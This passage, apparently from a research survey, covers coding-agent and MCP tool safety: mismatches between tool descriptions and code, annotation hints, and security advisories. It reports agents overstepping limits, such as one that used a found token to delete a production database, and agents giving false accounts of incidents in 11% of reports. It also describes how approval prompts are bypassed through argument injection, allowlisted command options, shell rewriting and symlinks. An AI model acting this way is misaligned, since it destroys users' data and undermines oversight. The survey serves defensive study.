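About three quarters of the cases concern a tool's functions. Overclaims account for 35.4%, perhaps because developers describe features they planned but never built. Undeclared side effects make up 24.8%, or about 470 tools, roughly one in forty of all the tools. The figure for side effects is a minimum because each case is counted only under its main kind, and a tool with a false claim about its function can also have a hidden effect.

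The cases also cluster, with 60% of them coming from the 8% of servers that have three or more inconsistent tools. On servers with several inconsistent tools, about two thirds of those tools have the server's most common kind of inconsistency, perhaps because developers reuse templates and habits.

Most tool descriptions seem to be informative. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes a program that predicted, from tool descriptions alone, which outside sources each tool takes data from. People who inspected the code confirmed the predictions for 93.7% of the tools. The program was less accurate at predicting what happens to outside text inside a tool. In 24 of the 38 data flows where its prediction wasn't fully correct, the code reduced the text to something like a count or a status code. Descriptions often leave out such details and state only what a tool is for.

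None of these percentages measures how often agents call misleading tools, because they count tools in catalogs regardless of how much people use them. Some of the tools may never run. Afsar (*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, 2026) tried to start 400 servers chosen at random from the JavaScript packages in MCP's official registry, and only 195 responded properly. Most of the rest failed to start. The percentages also go out of date quickly. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertise.

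### Three real tools

One of the inconsistent tools submits orders to MAX, a trading exchange. According to its description, the user must explicitly approve each order at a confirmation prompt. The code contains no such prompt and submits the order immediately. This is partly an overclaim, which can be harmful when the missing function is a safeguard, as it is here. The description gives a model or monitor reason to be less careful with the call, since the user is supposed to approve the order first.

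Even when the code contains a confirmation step, the step may not run. An MCP server can ask the user a question through the harness, but some harnesses can't relay it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 servers from the official registry and found 168 tools that by default ask the user this way before doing something destructive. If the harness can't relay the question, 130 of them can still run without an answer from a person. Of those, 30 go ahead without confirmation, and 100 accept a confirmation setting that the model can supply itself. A description that mentions user approval can therefore be true in one harness and false in another, so checking it against the server's code alone isn't enough.

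One document tool's description reads "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", but its code uploads the PDF to an external service. Shi and colleagues classify this as both an overclaim and a data leak, reading the description as a claim that the conversion is local. "Local" could also describe the file, which would make the description accurate but incomplete. Either way, it doesn't mention the upload, which somebody converting a confidential contract would want to know about.

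The third tool saves generated server code to a file and also changes the file's permissions to make it executable. Many developers would consider this part of saving server code, since the code is meant to run. It counts as an inconsistency because the tool's description mentions only the saving.

All three tools count equally in the 9.93%, and the study doesn't rank cases by severity. It also doesn't count how many people were harmed, because the researchers read code and did not observe the tools in use. Attackers have published some deceptive servers, but a count of inconsistencies can't separate these from honest mistakes.

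### MCPDiff's larger count

An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), examined 10,240 servers with a program called MCPDiff, which also uses a language model to summarize what the code does and what the documentation covers. MCPDiff then converts both summaries into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and computes how much of the code's functionality the documentation covers.

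| Match | Share covered | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 5,303 |
| Mostly | 80–100% | 3,544 |
| Partial | 40–80% | 1,079 |
| Rare | Under 40% | 314 |

Li and colleagues regard the bottom two groups, 13.6% of the servers, as substantially inconsistent. DCIChecker found a problem on 35% of servers, but the two figures measure different things. If one of a server's twenty functions secretly uploads data, the documentation still covers 95% of the functions, so Li and colleagues would put the server in the "mostly" group and consider the deviation acceptable. Shi and colleagues would count the server as affected. If Li and colleagues counted every server without a full match, their share would be 48%.

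The studies also compare the code with different texts. MCPDiff uses a project's README and manifest, which introduce the server as a whole, while DCIChecker uses the description of each tool that the model receives. The difference matters for longport-mcp, a server for a brokerage, whose documentation leaves out functions named submit_order and cancel_order. That omission could mislead a person deciding whether to install the server. But if the server offers these functions as tools, the model and anyone reviewing the calls will see their names, which indicate what they do.

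MCPDiff's analysis includes code that an agent might never reach, because it starts from every function that nothing else in the project calls, whether or not the function belongs to a tool. Li and colleagues highlight an undocumented function that can terminate any process on the machine. It is in mcpx-py, a toolkit for MCP developers, and an agent could trigger it only if a tool made it available.

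Li and colleagues don't count overclaims in this study, because they assume that a feature missing from the code poses no risk, though the order tool is a counterexample. Shi and colleagues rebuilt MCPDiff from its published description because they found no public version that would run in their setting. Their version caught 90 of the 197 real inconsistencies in their test. On the artificial cases, it caught 38 of 40 data leaks but only 11 of 40 overclaims, as expected from its design. The original might perform somewhat differently.

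In Li and colleagues' data, full matches fall from 53.5% among servers with fewer than ten stars on GitHub, where users can star projects they like, to 29.1% among those with 1,000 to 9,999. But rare matches also become less common, falling from 3.5% in the least popular group to none among the 19 most popular servers. Perhaps popular servers have more functions, so their documentation omits a few but seldom most of them.

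### Annotations and their accuracy

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) explain the four behavioral hints that a server can attach to a tool, and what a harness should assume when one is missing. A harness can act on these hints with a simple rule, but a model or a person has to interpret the text of a tool's description.

| Hint | Question | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
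| destructiveHint | Can it destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes |

The defaults treat a tool as unsafe, so a harness treats it as safe only after the developer claims that it is. The developer of a search_files tool that only searches files could set readOnlyHint to true and openWorldHint to false. For the version that also uploads queries, openWorldHint should be true.

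While the annotations were being designed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a harness could use a hint that it can't trust. The designers decided that harnesses should distrust hints from untrusted servers, but left each harness to decide how much weight to give a hint. That rule is still in Model Context Protocol's current specification, from July 2026. The documentation of an official programming toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and says developers should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers. The previous specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), applied the warning about untrusted servers to descriptions of tool behavior in general. The maintainers report that most harnesses trust a server if the user installed it. A harness may therefore trust a server's annotations even though the user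 has never looked at its code.

Of the 2,766 tools on the 195 servers that Afsar managed to start, 58.8% had no annotations, though all had valid schemas. Each server that offered tools annotated either all of them or none. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, surveyed 98,291 tools on remote servers and found that the hints in annotations were widely used but too coarse for many purposes. For example, if the connection drops during a payment, a harness can't use the hints to find out whether the payment went through or whether it can still be reversed. The Model Context Protocol project has set up a group to consider six proposals for changing the annotations, and whether some annotations should depend on the particular call.

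Measuring the hints' accuracy means comparing them with the code, and Yao and colleagues come closest to doing so. They studied whether anyone asks the user before a destructive call, which they define as one that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A rule-based program picked out possibly destructive tools, and two language models read the code of 366 of them, with a third settling disagreements. The models judged 269 to be destructive. Human reviewers checked 60 of the 366. They felt sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five, the models had called an action destructive that the reviewers considered reversible or harmless.

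After weighting to represent the registry, about 5.4% of the destructive tools had hints that marked them as read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step of their own. But the rule-based program had overlooked most destructive tools, and including an estimate for those raises the share to at least 10.6%. The share must be higher still among destructive tools that have annotations, because many have none.

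Some of these hints may be correct by the protocol's own definition. A tool that sends an email only adds something, so its developer can reasonably set destructiveHint to false, but Yao and colleagues count sending messages as destructive. Their figures also exclude false values of openWorldHint, the hint most relevant to hidden uploads.

Wrong hints matter only in harnesses that use them, and few do. Yao and colleagues traced the default behavior of 41 open-source harnesses and toolkits for building them. In 39, marking a tool as destructive made no difference because the harness either asks the user about the tool anyway or never asks. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, is the one that uses the annotations to decide whether to ask.

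Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every harness asked the user to approve any tool not annotated as safe. Across pairings of the destructive tools with 25 applications, the share in which a call would run without any enforced approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. However, for tools that had only looked destructive, the share of pairings in which the user gets an unnecessary prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The calculation assumes honest servers, since a dishonest one could avoid the prompt by falsely annotating a tool as safe.

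## What security reports and incidents show

Studies of tool code can show how common mismatches are, but not whether anyone has lost data because of one. The evidence on that comes mostly from security firms, which attack products to find their flaws, and from users whose files have disappeared. Many of these cases involve two features that operating systems have had for decades: programs accept options in the same list as file names, and links can make one path lead to another.

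### A file name that becomes an option

The file called "-old", the earlier example of argument injection, causes the same problem for ls, the Unix program that lists files:

```
ls -old       describes the current folder
ls -- -old    lists the file named -old
ls ./-old     lists the same file
```

In the first line, ls treats the word as three one-letter options, o, l and d. Together they make ls show details of a folder itself rather than the files in it. Because the command contains no file name, ls describes the current folder and shows no error. An agent that ran this command could report the folder's date as the file's.

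A program like ls receives one list of words, with nothing to mark which ones the developer wrote and which came from a file name, so it treats words that start with a hyphen as options.

A tool's code can pass the name to `ls` in a shell string, which is one line of text that a shell runs, or in an argument array, which is a list of separate words that goes directly to `ls`.

| What the code passes on | How ls interprets it |
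|---|---|
| Shell string: `ls March report` | Two names, "March" and "report" |
| Array: `["ls", "March report"]` | One name, "March report" |
| Array: `["ls", "-old"]` | Three options and no name |
| Array: `["ls", "--", "-old"]` | One name, "-old" |

The array solves the problem with the space but not the one with the hyphen. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in October 2025, reports that most agent systems already start commands without a shell, but that many don't check the options. RCE stands for remote code execution, which means an outsider can run code of their choice on someone's machine.

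The remedy in the last row is a bare "--". Many command-line programs treat everything after it as plain values, even if it starts with a hyphen. Trail of Bits advises developers to put this separator before every value that comes from outside. Some programs don't follow the convention, and others still take a single hyphen to mean "read from standard input" wherever it appears. The separator also protects only the values after it, so a model that can write the whole command can put options before it or leave it out.

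A fixed template lets the model fill in one value of a command and change nothing else. The developer writes the rest, including all the options and the separator. A narrow tool such as search_files puts a template like this behind its own schema, and its code can reject odd values before building the command. Trail of Bits considers this design much safer than a list of approved commands, though less safe than a sandbox. A narrow tool that leaves out the separator is still open to argument injection, however well its schema is designed. The developer can also search with the programming language's own file functions, so that no second program interprets the value.

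### Approving a command by its name

A harness's allowlist often contains only the names of commands. The date command, for example, prints the current time, but an administrator can also use it, with a different option, to set the computer's clock. Whoever allowed "date" was probably thinking only of printing the time.

Common tools for searching files and managing code have many options, some of which write files or start other programs. Trail of Bits found that three popular agents would run arbitrary code without approval through the options of pre-approved commands. To exploit this, an attacker has to influence the commands the agent requests, for instance through a comment in code that the agent reads. Trail of Bits didn't name the agents because disclosure to the vendors was still under way. It recommends sandboxing as the main fix.

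Command options are hard to check. Trail of Bits points out that a harness can't block all of them without breaking the commands' ordinary uses. Blocking only the dangerous ones requires knowing every option of every allowed program, and there are hundreds of options. A developer who wants to keep an allowlist would do better to list complete command templates, which limit what the agent may do as well as which programs it may use.

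Approvals that a user gives during a session can be too broad in the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows an approval prompt from Codex, which had been told to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a dense line of shell script and included an option to stop asking before using sed, a text-editing program, to change files in place. Choosing that option would also approve later edits to other files. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

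### Filters that check something else

Other harnesses filter commands by checking their text for signs of danger. The shell rewrites that text before running it, so the command that runs may differ from the one the filter approved. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, from June 2026, reports that ten of eleven popular open-source agents could run destructive commands because the protection between the model and the shell was weak, missing or disabled. It recommends either full parsing or a sandbox.

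That count combines quite different failures. Three of the ten agents compared a command's raw text with a list of patterns, and two split the command into words first, which helped but left gaps. Three had no filter and relied on a person to approve commands. The last two ran everything in a container, a kind of sandbox. In a test of one of them, a destructive command damaged only the disposable container. These two still count as vulnerable because users can switch them to a local mode without the container.

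Adversa AI gives two preconditions for an attack. First, the model has to issue the harmful command. In the live tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to issue the command when asked directly, but issued it when it appeared to be a routine part of a project. Other models may behave differently. Second, the commands have to run without a person checking them, either because the user has turned on automatic execution or because the agent is running outside its container. Automatic execution is common in systems that build and test software unattended.

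The eleventh agent, a coding assistant called Continue, parses each command more fully. It splits the command into words as the shell would and applies its rules again to commands nested inside others. If the meaning depends on something the shell will fill in later, such as a variable, Continue asks the user. It also refuses a short list of destructive commands even if the user's settings would allow them. Because it errs towards blocking, it will sometimes ask about harmless commands.

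Adversa AI gave this checker 21 disguised commands, and it allowed none to run without permission. In live tests of the default mode, Continue blocked or asked about all 24 harmful commands. But its command-line version has an automatic mode that skips the questions. In that mode, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, and the other six were on the list of refused commands. Adversa AI says the parser still misses some cases. It is good design for a checker to ask when it can't interpret a command, but if nobody is there to answer, it has to refuse the command.

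*Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five security advisories from 13 to 16 October 2026. They cover four coding agents and a toolkit for building agents, all of which could run something that no approval step had properly checked. Three of the five have a confirmed fix.

| Product | What went wrong | Precondition | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | The approval check and the shell interpreted a command differently | Some commands may run without asking | Version 2.25.4, from 12 September |
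| Roo Code | The approval check and the shell interpreted a command differently | Automatic approval is on | None, because the project has ended |
| JetBrains Junie CLI | A project's MCP settings could run code | The project is untrusted | Version 26.8.3 |
| Z.ai ZCode | The agent connected to a project's MCP servers without asking | Someone opens an untrusted project | Unclear |
| Claude Agent SDK for Python | A session identifier could act as an option | An application accepts identifiers from outsiders | Version 0.2.121, from 17 July |

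The last of these is argument injection in the strict sense. The toolkit passed a saved session's identifier to a command-line program, which treated a value starting with a hyphen as an option. Applications that created and stored their own identifiers were not at risk. The fix came out three months before the advisory, so developers who update regularly already had it. Roo Code's users are worse off because nobody maintains the extension, though they can still install and run it.

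In the Junie and ZCode cases, there was no approval step for the attacker to get past. Claude Code prompts the user for approval before it uses MCP servers that a project lists, but Cornelißen notes that it can't do this in non-interactive runs and loads the servers anyway.

### Links and approval prompts

A perfect parser would still not know which file a path leads to. A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file or folder, and the operating system follows it automatically. Suppose Anna keeps her gardening notes in her diary and has put a link to it in her garden project:

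```
/home/anna/garden/notes.txt  ->  /home/anna/diary.txt
```

An agent working on the project tries to add a line to notes.txt. The harness confirms that the path is inside the garden folder and asks Anna to approve an edit to notes.txt. When she agrees, the operating system works through the path one part at a time until it reaches the link, continues with the path stored there, and opens the diary. Anna knows about the link and isn't surprised, but someone who had downloaded the project from a stranger might be.

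The harness can resolve the path before asking, which means following any links to find the real file's location. It should check that location and display it, so that the prompt asks about /home/anna/diary.txt and warns that the file is outside the project. It has to resolve the whole path, because any folder along the way may also be a link. The resolved path may be out of date if somebody changes a link after the prompt appears.

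Wiz's *GhostApproval*, from July 2026, reports that links in a malicious project could make six coding assistants (Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf) change sensitive files outside the project. The developer first had to open the project and ask the assistant to set it up or follow the project's instructions. Amazon, Cursor and Google have fixed the problem. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the report but not released a fix when Wiz published it.

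Resolving the link and showing its real target in the prompt would have been enough for only three of the six tools. Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity showed the user the link's name instead of its target. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file first and then offered to undo the change, and Augment didn't ask at all. These three also needed to get the user's approval before writing anything, which Wiz recommends along with resolving links and warning about files outside the project.

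In several tests the model had noticed the problem. Claude Code's model wrote in its reasoning that the file was a link to a settings file, but the dialog showed the user only an edit to "project_settings.json". Ordinary code in the harness should still resolve the path, since it can do so every time and a model may not notice the link.

### The dispute over consent

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report in February 2026 as outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. It did not consider the scenario a vulnerability in Claude Code because users must confirm that they trust a folder before Claude Code starts work in it, and the user had also approved the edit. Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information, and that someone who approves an edit to one file has not agreed to a change in another. Wiz calls this a question of design philosophy and doesn't claim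 to have settled it, but notes that Amazon, Cursor and Google treated the behavior as a flaw.

Wiz has the better argument about the edit prompt, though Anthropic is partly right. Trusting a malicious project is dangerous with or without links, because a developer who builds and runs its code has already let a stranger's program onto the machine, and an accurate edit prompt won't help with that. But the agent still asks about individual edits after the developer has trusted the folder. Those prompts are there in case the developer shouldn't have trusted it or the agent has made a mistake, and they can't help if they display the wrong file. If Anna didn't know that her gardening notes and her diary were the same file, approving a change to the notes wouldn't mean she agreed to change the diary.

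The dates are also in dispute. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July 2026 that, after an internal review, it had shipped a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Wiz's table of affected products lists a later version of Claude Code, 2.1.42, and Wiz doesn't explain how this fits with Anthropic's account. Perhaps the early warning didn't cover the case Wiz tested. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onwards resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files. So both companies now think users should see this information, even if they disagree about who is responsible when it is missing.

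Even an accurate prompt doesn't ensure that the user makes an informed decision. In one user report collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent repeatedly deleted configuration files while its user approved each deletion without reading the prompt. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of their 290 reports, often because users had switched off the prompts altogether. Better prompts would help most if users also saw fewer of them.

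### A tool that copied emails

Trail of Bits, Adversa AI and Wiz demonstrated their attacks themselves, but in 2025 somebody published a deceptive tool that real users installed. An impostor took the code of an MCP server from Postmark, a company that delivers emails for other businesses, and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Postmark, the impostor built up trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly blind-copied emails to an outside server. OSV's malware database entry *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) records the same change in the same version.

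Shi and colleagues classify this kind of hidden side effect as data leakage. The model made an ordinary call to send an email, and the email arrived. The server added the extra recipient, so it wasn't among the call's arguments, and a prompt that displayed them in full would not have revealed it. Comparing the code with the description would have exposed the change, but only if someone checked the new version, because earlier versions didn't add the recipient.

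The reports establish that the package secretly copied emails, but not how many. Koi, the security firm that discovered the change, estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day, but calls this a guess. It assumed that about a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gives 300 organizations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox, an email company, gives a total of 1,643 downloads before the package was removed, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 a week unless almost all of them came in a single week. Automated systems also download packages, so a download isn't the same as a user.

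### Deletions that went further than expected

Accidents are a useful comparison because nobody designed them to get past a check. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which summarizes a TechRadar report, describes one from September 2026, when a developer asked Claude Code to copy some files, correct the copies and test them without touching the originals. The test folder contained 614 Windows folder links that led to the developer's working files. When the agent cleaned up, it didn't recognize them as links and deleted files in the real folders too. It removed about 55,550 files in less than two minutes. Only about 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted, and 48,218 belonged to the working environment.

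The agent then told the developer that it had broken something. The deletion had also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the contents needed to restore the files were gone. This is one user's account, and the original Reddit post has since disappeared. As in Anna's garden project, a path inside the permitted folder led outside it. The developer had good reason to trust the folder, because the files and links were their own.

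Other users have lost data because a shell or storage system gave an ordinary-looking name a special meaning. Zhong and colleagues report that an agent tried to delete a file named "~" without marking the name as plain text. The shell replaces that character with the path of the user's home folder, so the command deleted the home folder. In another of their cases, an agent copied files from Apple's iCloud storage and then deleted the originals. The copying had appeared to work, but the files' contents had never been downloaded to the computer, so the copies were empty placeholders and 110 legal documents were lost. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records a similar case from November 2025, in which a user reported that Google Antigravity had deleted an entire drive while trying to clear a project's temporary files.

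OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), explained that most often the model had tried to point the variable HOME, which normally holds the location of the home folder, to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home folder by mistake. In these cases the user had given the agent full access, without a sandbox or automatic review. Reading a command that deletes "HOME" isn't enough to tell which folder the variable stands for at that moment.

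Calls to remote services can also have unexpected effects. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, reports that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and that the deletion took one request and nine seconds. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. In that account, nobody had told the agent to delete the database. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found an access token on the user's computer and decided that deletion was a reasonable step. The token gave access to the whole account, far more than the task required.

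The request plainly asked for a deletion, so a reviewer would have understood its purpose. But Railway carried out such deletions immediately when they were requested through its API, whereas its dashboard waited 48 hours so that users could change their minds. The deletion also extended to the backups, which no longer appeared as available. Railway's API documentation did warn that the deletion was permanent. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, about data that another customer lost on 13 April, a Railway employee quotes that warning and explains that the 48-hour delay applies only to the dashboard.

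Railway later recovered PocketOS's data. It now delays deletions through either route by 48 hours, and also delays the deletion of backups. This fix can work even if someone misjudges the call beforehand. It would not have helped the senders of the copied emails, because they could not recall messages a stranger had already received.

### What 290 reports can and cannot measure

Zhong and colleagues found that such cases recur across many products. They gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about how 13 harnesses use files. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Most reports came from GitHub, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. Confirmed harm is described in 158 reports, a demonstrated attack in 49, and a weakness with no demonstrated impact in 83. The researchers labeled 100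 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

| Contributing cause | Reports (of 290) |
|---|---|
| The model pursued the wrong goal | 76 |
| A filter judged a command's text and missed its effect | 52 |
| The model did more than the user asked | 50 |
| An approval prompt didn't reveal what would happen | 31 |
| The model chose a sensible action but used the tool incorrectly | 27 |

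A report can have several causes, so the rows overlap. Filters, prompts and incorrect tool use are common, and are the causes closest to a mismatch between a call and its effect. But in many other cases, the agent's call did exactly what it appeared to do and was unwanted. Reading those calls more accurately helps only if the reader also knows what the user wants.

The collection also suggests that an agent's own account isn't a reliable safeguard. Where the agent's reaction was known, it continued as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, recognized the harm and apologized in 21%, and gave a false account of what had happened in 11%. The developer with the 614 links heard about the deletion from the agent, which was unusual.

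These percentages describe the reports, not agents in general. People rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong, and nobody knows how many there were. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the 290 reports, but a popular product with a public list of problems will collect more reports than an obscure one, even if the popular product is safer. People also can't report harm they don't notice. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known. The 8% in which they remained unaware were reported by security researchers and typically involved stolen passwords or keys. The reports therefore probably overrepresent deleted folders and underrepresent silent uploads.

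Security firms' reports are also selective. Trail of Bits describes three successful attacks but doesn't say how many agents it tried. Adversa AI chose its agents by popularity, which makes its count more informative, but it had already found the flaw in one agent before it tested the other ten. Wiz also expanded its tests after a first success. These firms have a commercial interest in the problem, and Wiz's report advertises its detection product. A test that finds nothing is less useful as advertising, so firms are less likely to publish it.

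This selection affects the counts much more than the findings themselves. Amazon, Cursor and Google changed their products to fix the reported flaws, which is strong evidence that the flaws were real, and similar flaws in so many independently built agents are unlikely to be a coincidence. Measuring how often attackers use these flaws would require records from ordinary sessions, including those in which nothing went wrong. The companies that run the agents are best placed to collect them. OpenAI's published explanation of its deletions identifies the most common circumstances but gives neither an exact number of cases nor the number of sessions in which they occurred.

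## How models handle misleading descriptions and ambiguous parameters

Before a harness or a shell can misinterpret a call, a model has to write it, and the model may already have misunderstood the tool or the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out everything before 03/04/2026, and the model produces this call:

```
delete_records(before="03/04/2026", scope="all")
```

Most Americans would read the date as 4 March and most Europeans as 3 April, a difference of thirty days of records. The scope could mean all of the user's own records, all records in the open project, or all records in the company's account. That makes six possible deletions, and more if "all" might include archived records or "before" might refer to when a record was last changed rather than created. The schema requires two pieces of text, so the call is valid under every reading.

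A misunderstanding about a parameter can arise between the user and the model or between the model and the tool. A clearer schema can ensure that the model and the tool interpret a date the same way, but the model could still misinterpret which date the user meant.

Numbers without units are also ambiguous. A parameter called "duration" could be in minutes or hours. The calendar tool in Gurram's experiments uses the name "duration_minutes", which makes the unit clear to any model that can see the name. Gurram's harness originally hid the parameter names, and some models guessed "duration", which the tool rejected. In a second run with the schemas visible, GPT-4o-mini's share of correct results rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

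Defaults are harder to spot. If the model leaves out the scope, the tool applies a default that doesn't appear in the call. A reviewer could easily assume that the call affects only the open project when the default is the whole account.

A service can also ignore an argument without reporting an error. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a review of how agents fail, cites a search tool for PubMed, a database of medical papers, that misinterpreted a date filter and returned papers from 2024 instead of 2020. The review also cites a photo service that accepted an invalid web address and reported success. An agent can catch the PubMed error by checking the dates of the results, but if delete_records ignored its date filter, the agent would find out only after the records were gone.

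### Changing names and descriptions

Models also have to choose between tools that look alike. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that 73% of the tool names it examined were repeated, and that thousands of descriptions gave parameters the wrong meaning. In its controlled experiment, flaws in how a description explained the tool's function most affected which tool a model selected (11.6%), followed by inaccuracies (8.8%).

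*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, on 16 simulated tools. With clear names, descriptions and requests, the models got 97.9% of the tasks right. Replacing the tools' names with less clear ones lowered this to 93.0%, and making the descriptions more abstract lowered it to 92.7%. Accuracy fell further, to 77.3%, when the user's request was indirect, incomplete, distracting or contradictory.

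About nine in ten failures in both groups began with the choice of the wrong tool, which affects which remedies work. On 30 tasks with altered requests, GPT-5.4 mini got 21 right with or without an instruction to reason carefully about the arguments. On 30 tasks with altered tool names, it also got 21 right, but it got all 30 right once the researchers added plain aliases beside the names. The samples are small, but renaming a tool takes little work.

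The models did worst, at 45.5%, when the researchers damaged the tools' results. Some of those tasks had no recoverable answer, although a person could recover at least part of the answer in 41 of 60 cases where information was missing. This suggests that an agent may not notice from the results that a tool ignored a filter.

### Acting on a vague request

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied something close to the delete_records problem in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They took 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a software project, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether the job affected a shared or production system. The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same. Five combinations of harness and model ran all 2,208 prompts without anyone approving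 individual actions.

The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the combination. Among runs in which they acted, the range was 56% to 68%. The paper's abstract gives this higher range for all runs, but the results show that it applies only to runs with an action.

How clearly the prompt identified the target made the most difference. When the prompt named a unique target, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. This fell to 8.6% when the prompt gave only a phrase like "the old one", which fitted several candidates. Some of this drop is expected, since an agent that picks one of several candidates will often pick wrongly. But the agents could have asked which one was meant, and they still acted in 36% to 81% of those runs. They acted almost as often when the stakes were higher, in 64.0%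 of runs where the prompt placed the job on a shared or production system and 65.5% of the others.

How often agents asked questions depended on both the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in about 40% of runs and DeepSeek V4 in less than 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but in 10.5% in the OpenCode harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that agents ask more often when the harness has a dedicated tool for asking questions, but they didn't test this separately.

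In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They made parts of 48 tasks ambiguous or removed those parts, and ran five models in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the original task and followed all its rules.

| What the agent received | Completed | Kept to the rules | Succeeded |
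|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| No goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Context here means details such as which file or data source to use. The zero in the last row is harsh, because the evaluation applied rules that nobody had told the agents. The result is still useful because the first number in the row shows that the agents completed as many tasks as they did with full instructions, so a test that checked only task completion would have missed the violations.

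Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They gave each run that contained a question the same agent's average result on the fully specified task. This raised estimated success from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with no goal, but only from zero to 3.2% on tasks with missing rules, because the agents rarely asked. An agent can tell that it lacks a goal, but it has little reason to suspect a rule that nobody has mentioned. Similarly, an agent can see that 03/04/2026 is ambiguous and ask about it, but nothing prompts it to ask whether the company has to keep some of the records for a court case if neither the request nor the tool mentions this.

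### How researchers decide what counts as correct

All these percentages depend on how the researchers check the results, and Gurram's study shows how much that can matter. Its benchmark has 2,000 core tasks, mostly about calendars, weather and medical records. The reference answers stored with the tasks only describe the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", rather than give the answer. A simple check for matching text therefore accepts almost any reply that mentions Mumbai.

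By that check, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 63.4% of 306 runs right. Gurram then scored the same runs with a program called a structured validator. It checks four things:

- whether the agent called the required tools;
- whether the calls ran with the right arguments;
- whether any stored data ended up as it should;
- whether the values in the answer match what the correct calls return.

The score fell to 5.6%. In 94% of the runs, the model used no tool. It usually wrote a call and a final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. In about half of the runs, the model invented results and presented them as tool output. The harness caused part of this problem, since another model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format.

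Human judges didn't solve the problem, because they had the same uninformative references. Three people labeled 100 runs and agreed closely with one another, but they disagreed with the validator on 18. When Gurram compared those 18 with the tools' correct output, the validator was right on 16, the people were right on none, and two were unclear. The benchmark's own lists of correct calls contradicted the user's request in 38% of the tasks that could be checked. Gurram's validator derives the correct calls from the request instead.

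The choice of check can reverse a finding. The 22-point rise in wrong answers reported earlier for Gurram's swapped arguments was measured with the validator. Where the altered call ran without errors, the rise was 44.7 points. Under the text-matching check, the share of wrong answers fell by 3.2 points. A model that never runs its calls also appears unaffected by wrong arguments, so a benchmark with a poor check can score it as robust.

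Even accurate scoring only measures how models behave in the test environment. Zheng and colleagues point out that their fixed local tools lack the logins, rate limits, lasting side effects and odd error messages of real services, and that each task involves only one step. Ji and colleagues replaced heavier services with imitations, and accept only one action per task as correct, although a sensible agent might choose another. The researchers in all of these experiments also chose how many requests would be vague. The results are good evidence of what makes errors more likely, but they don't show how often real users write vague requests or how many wrong calls those users would catch in time.

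### Tool poisoning

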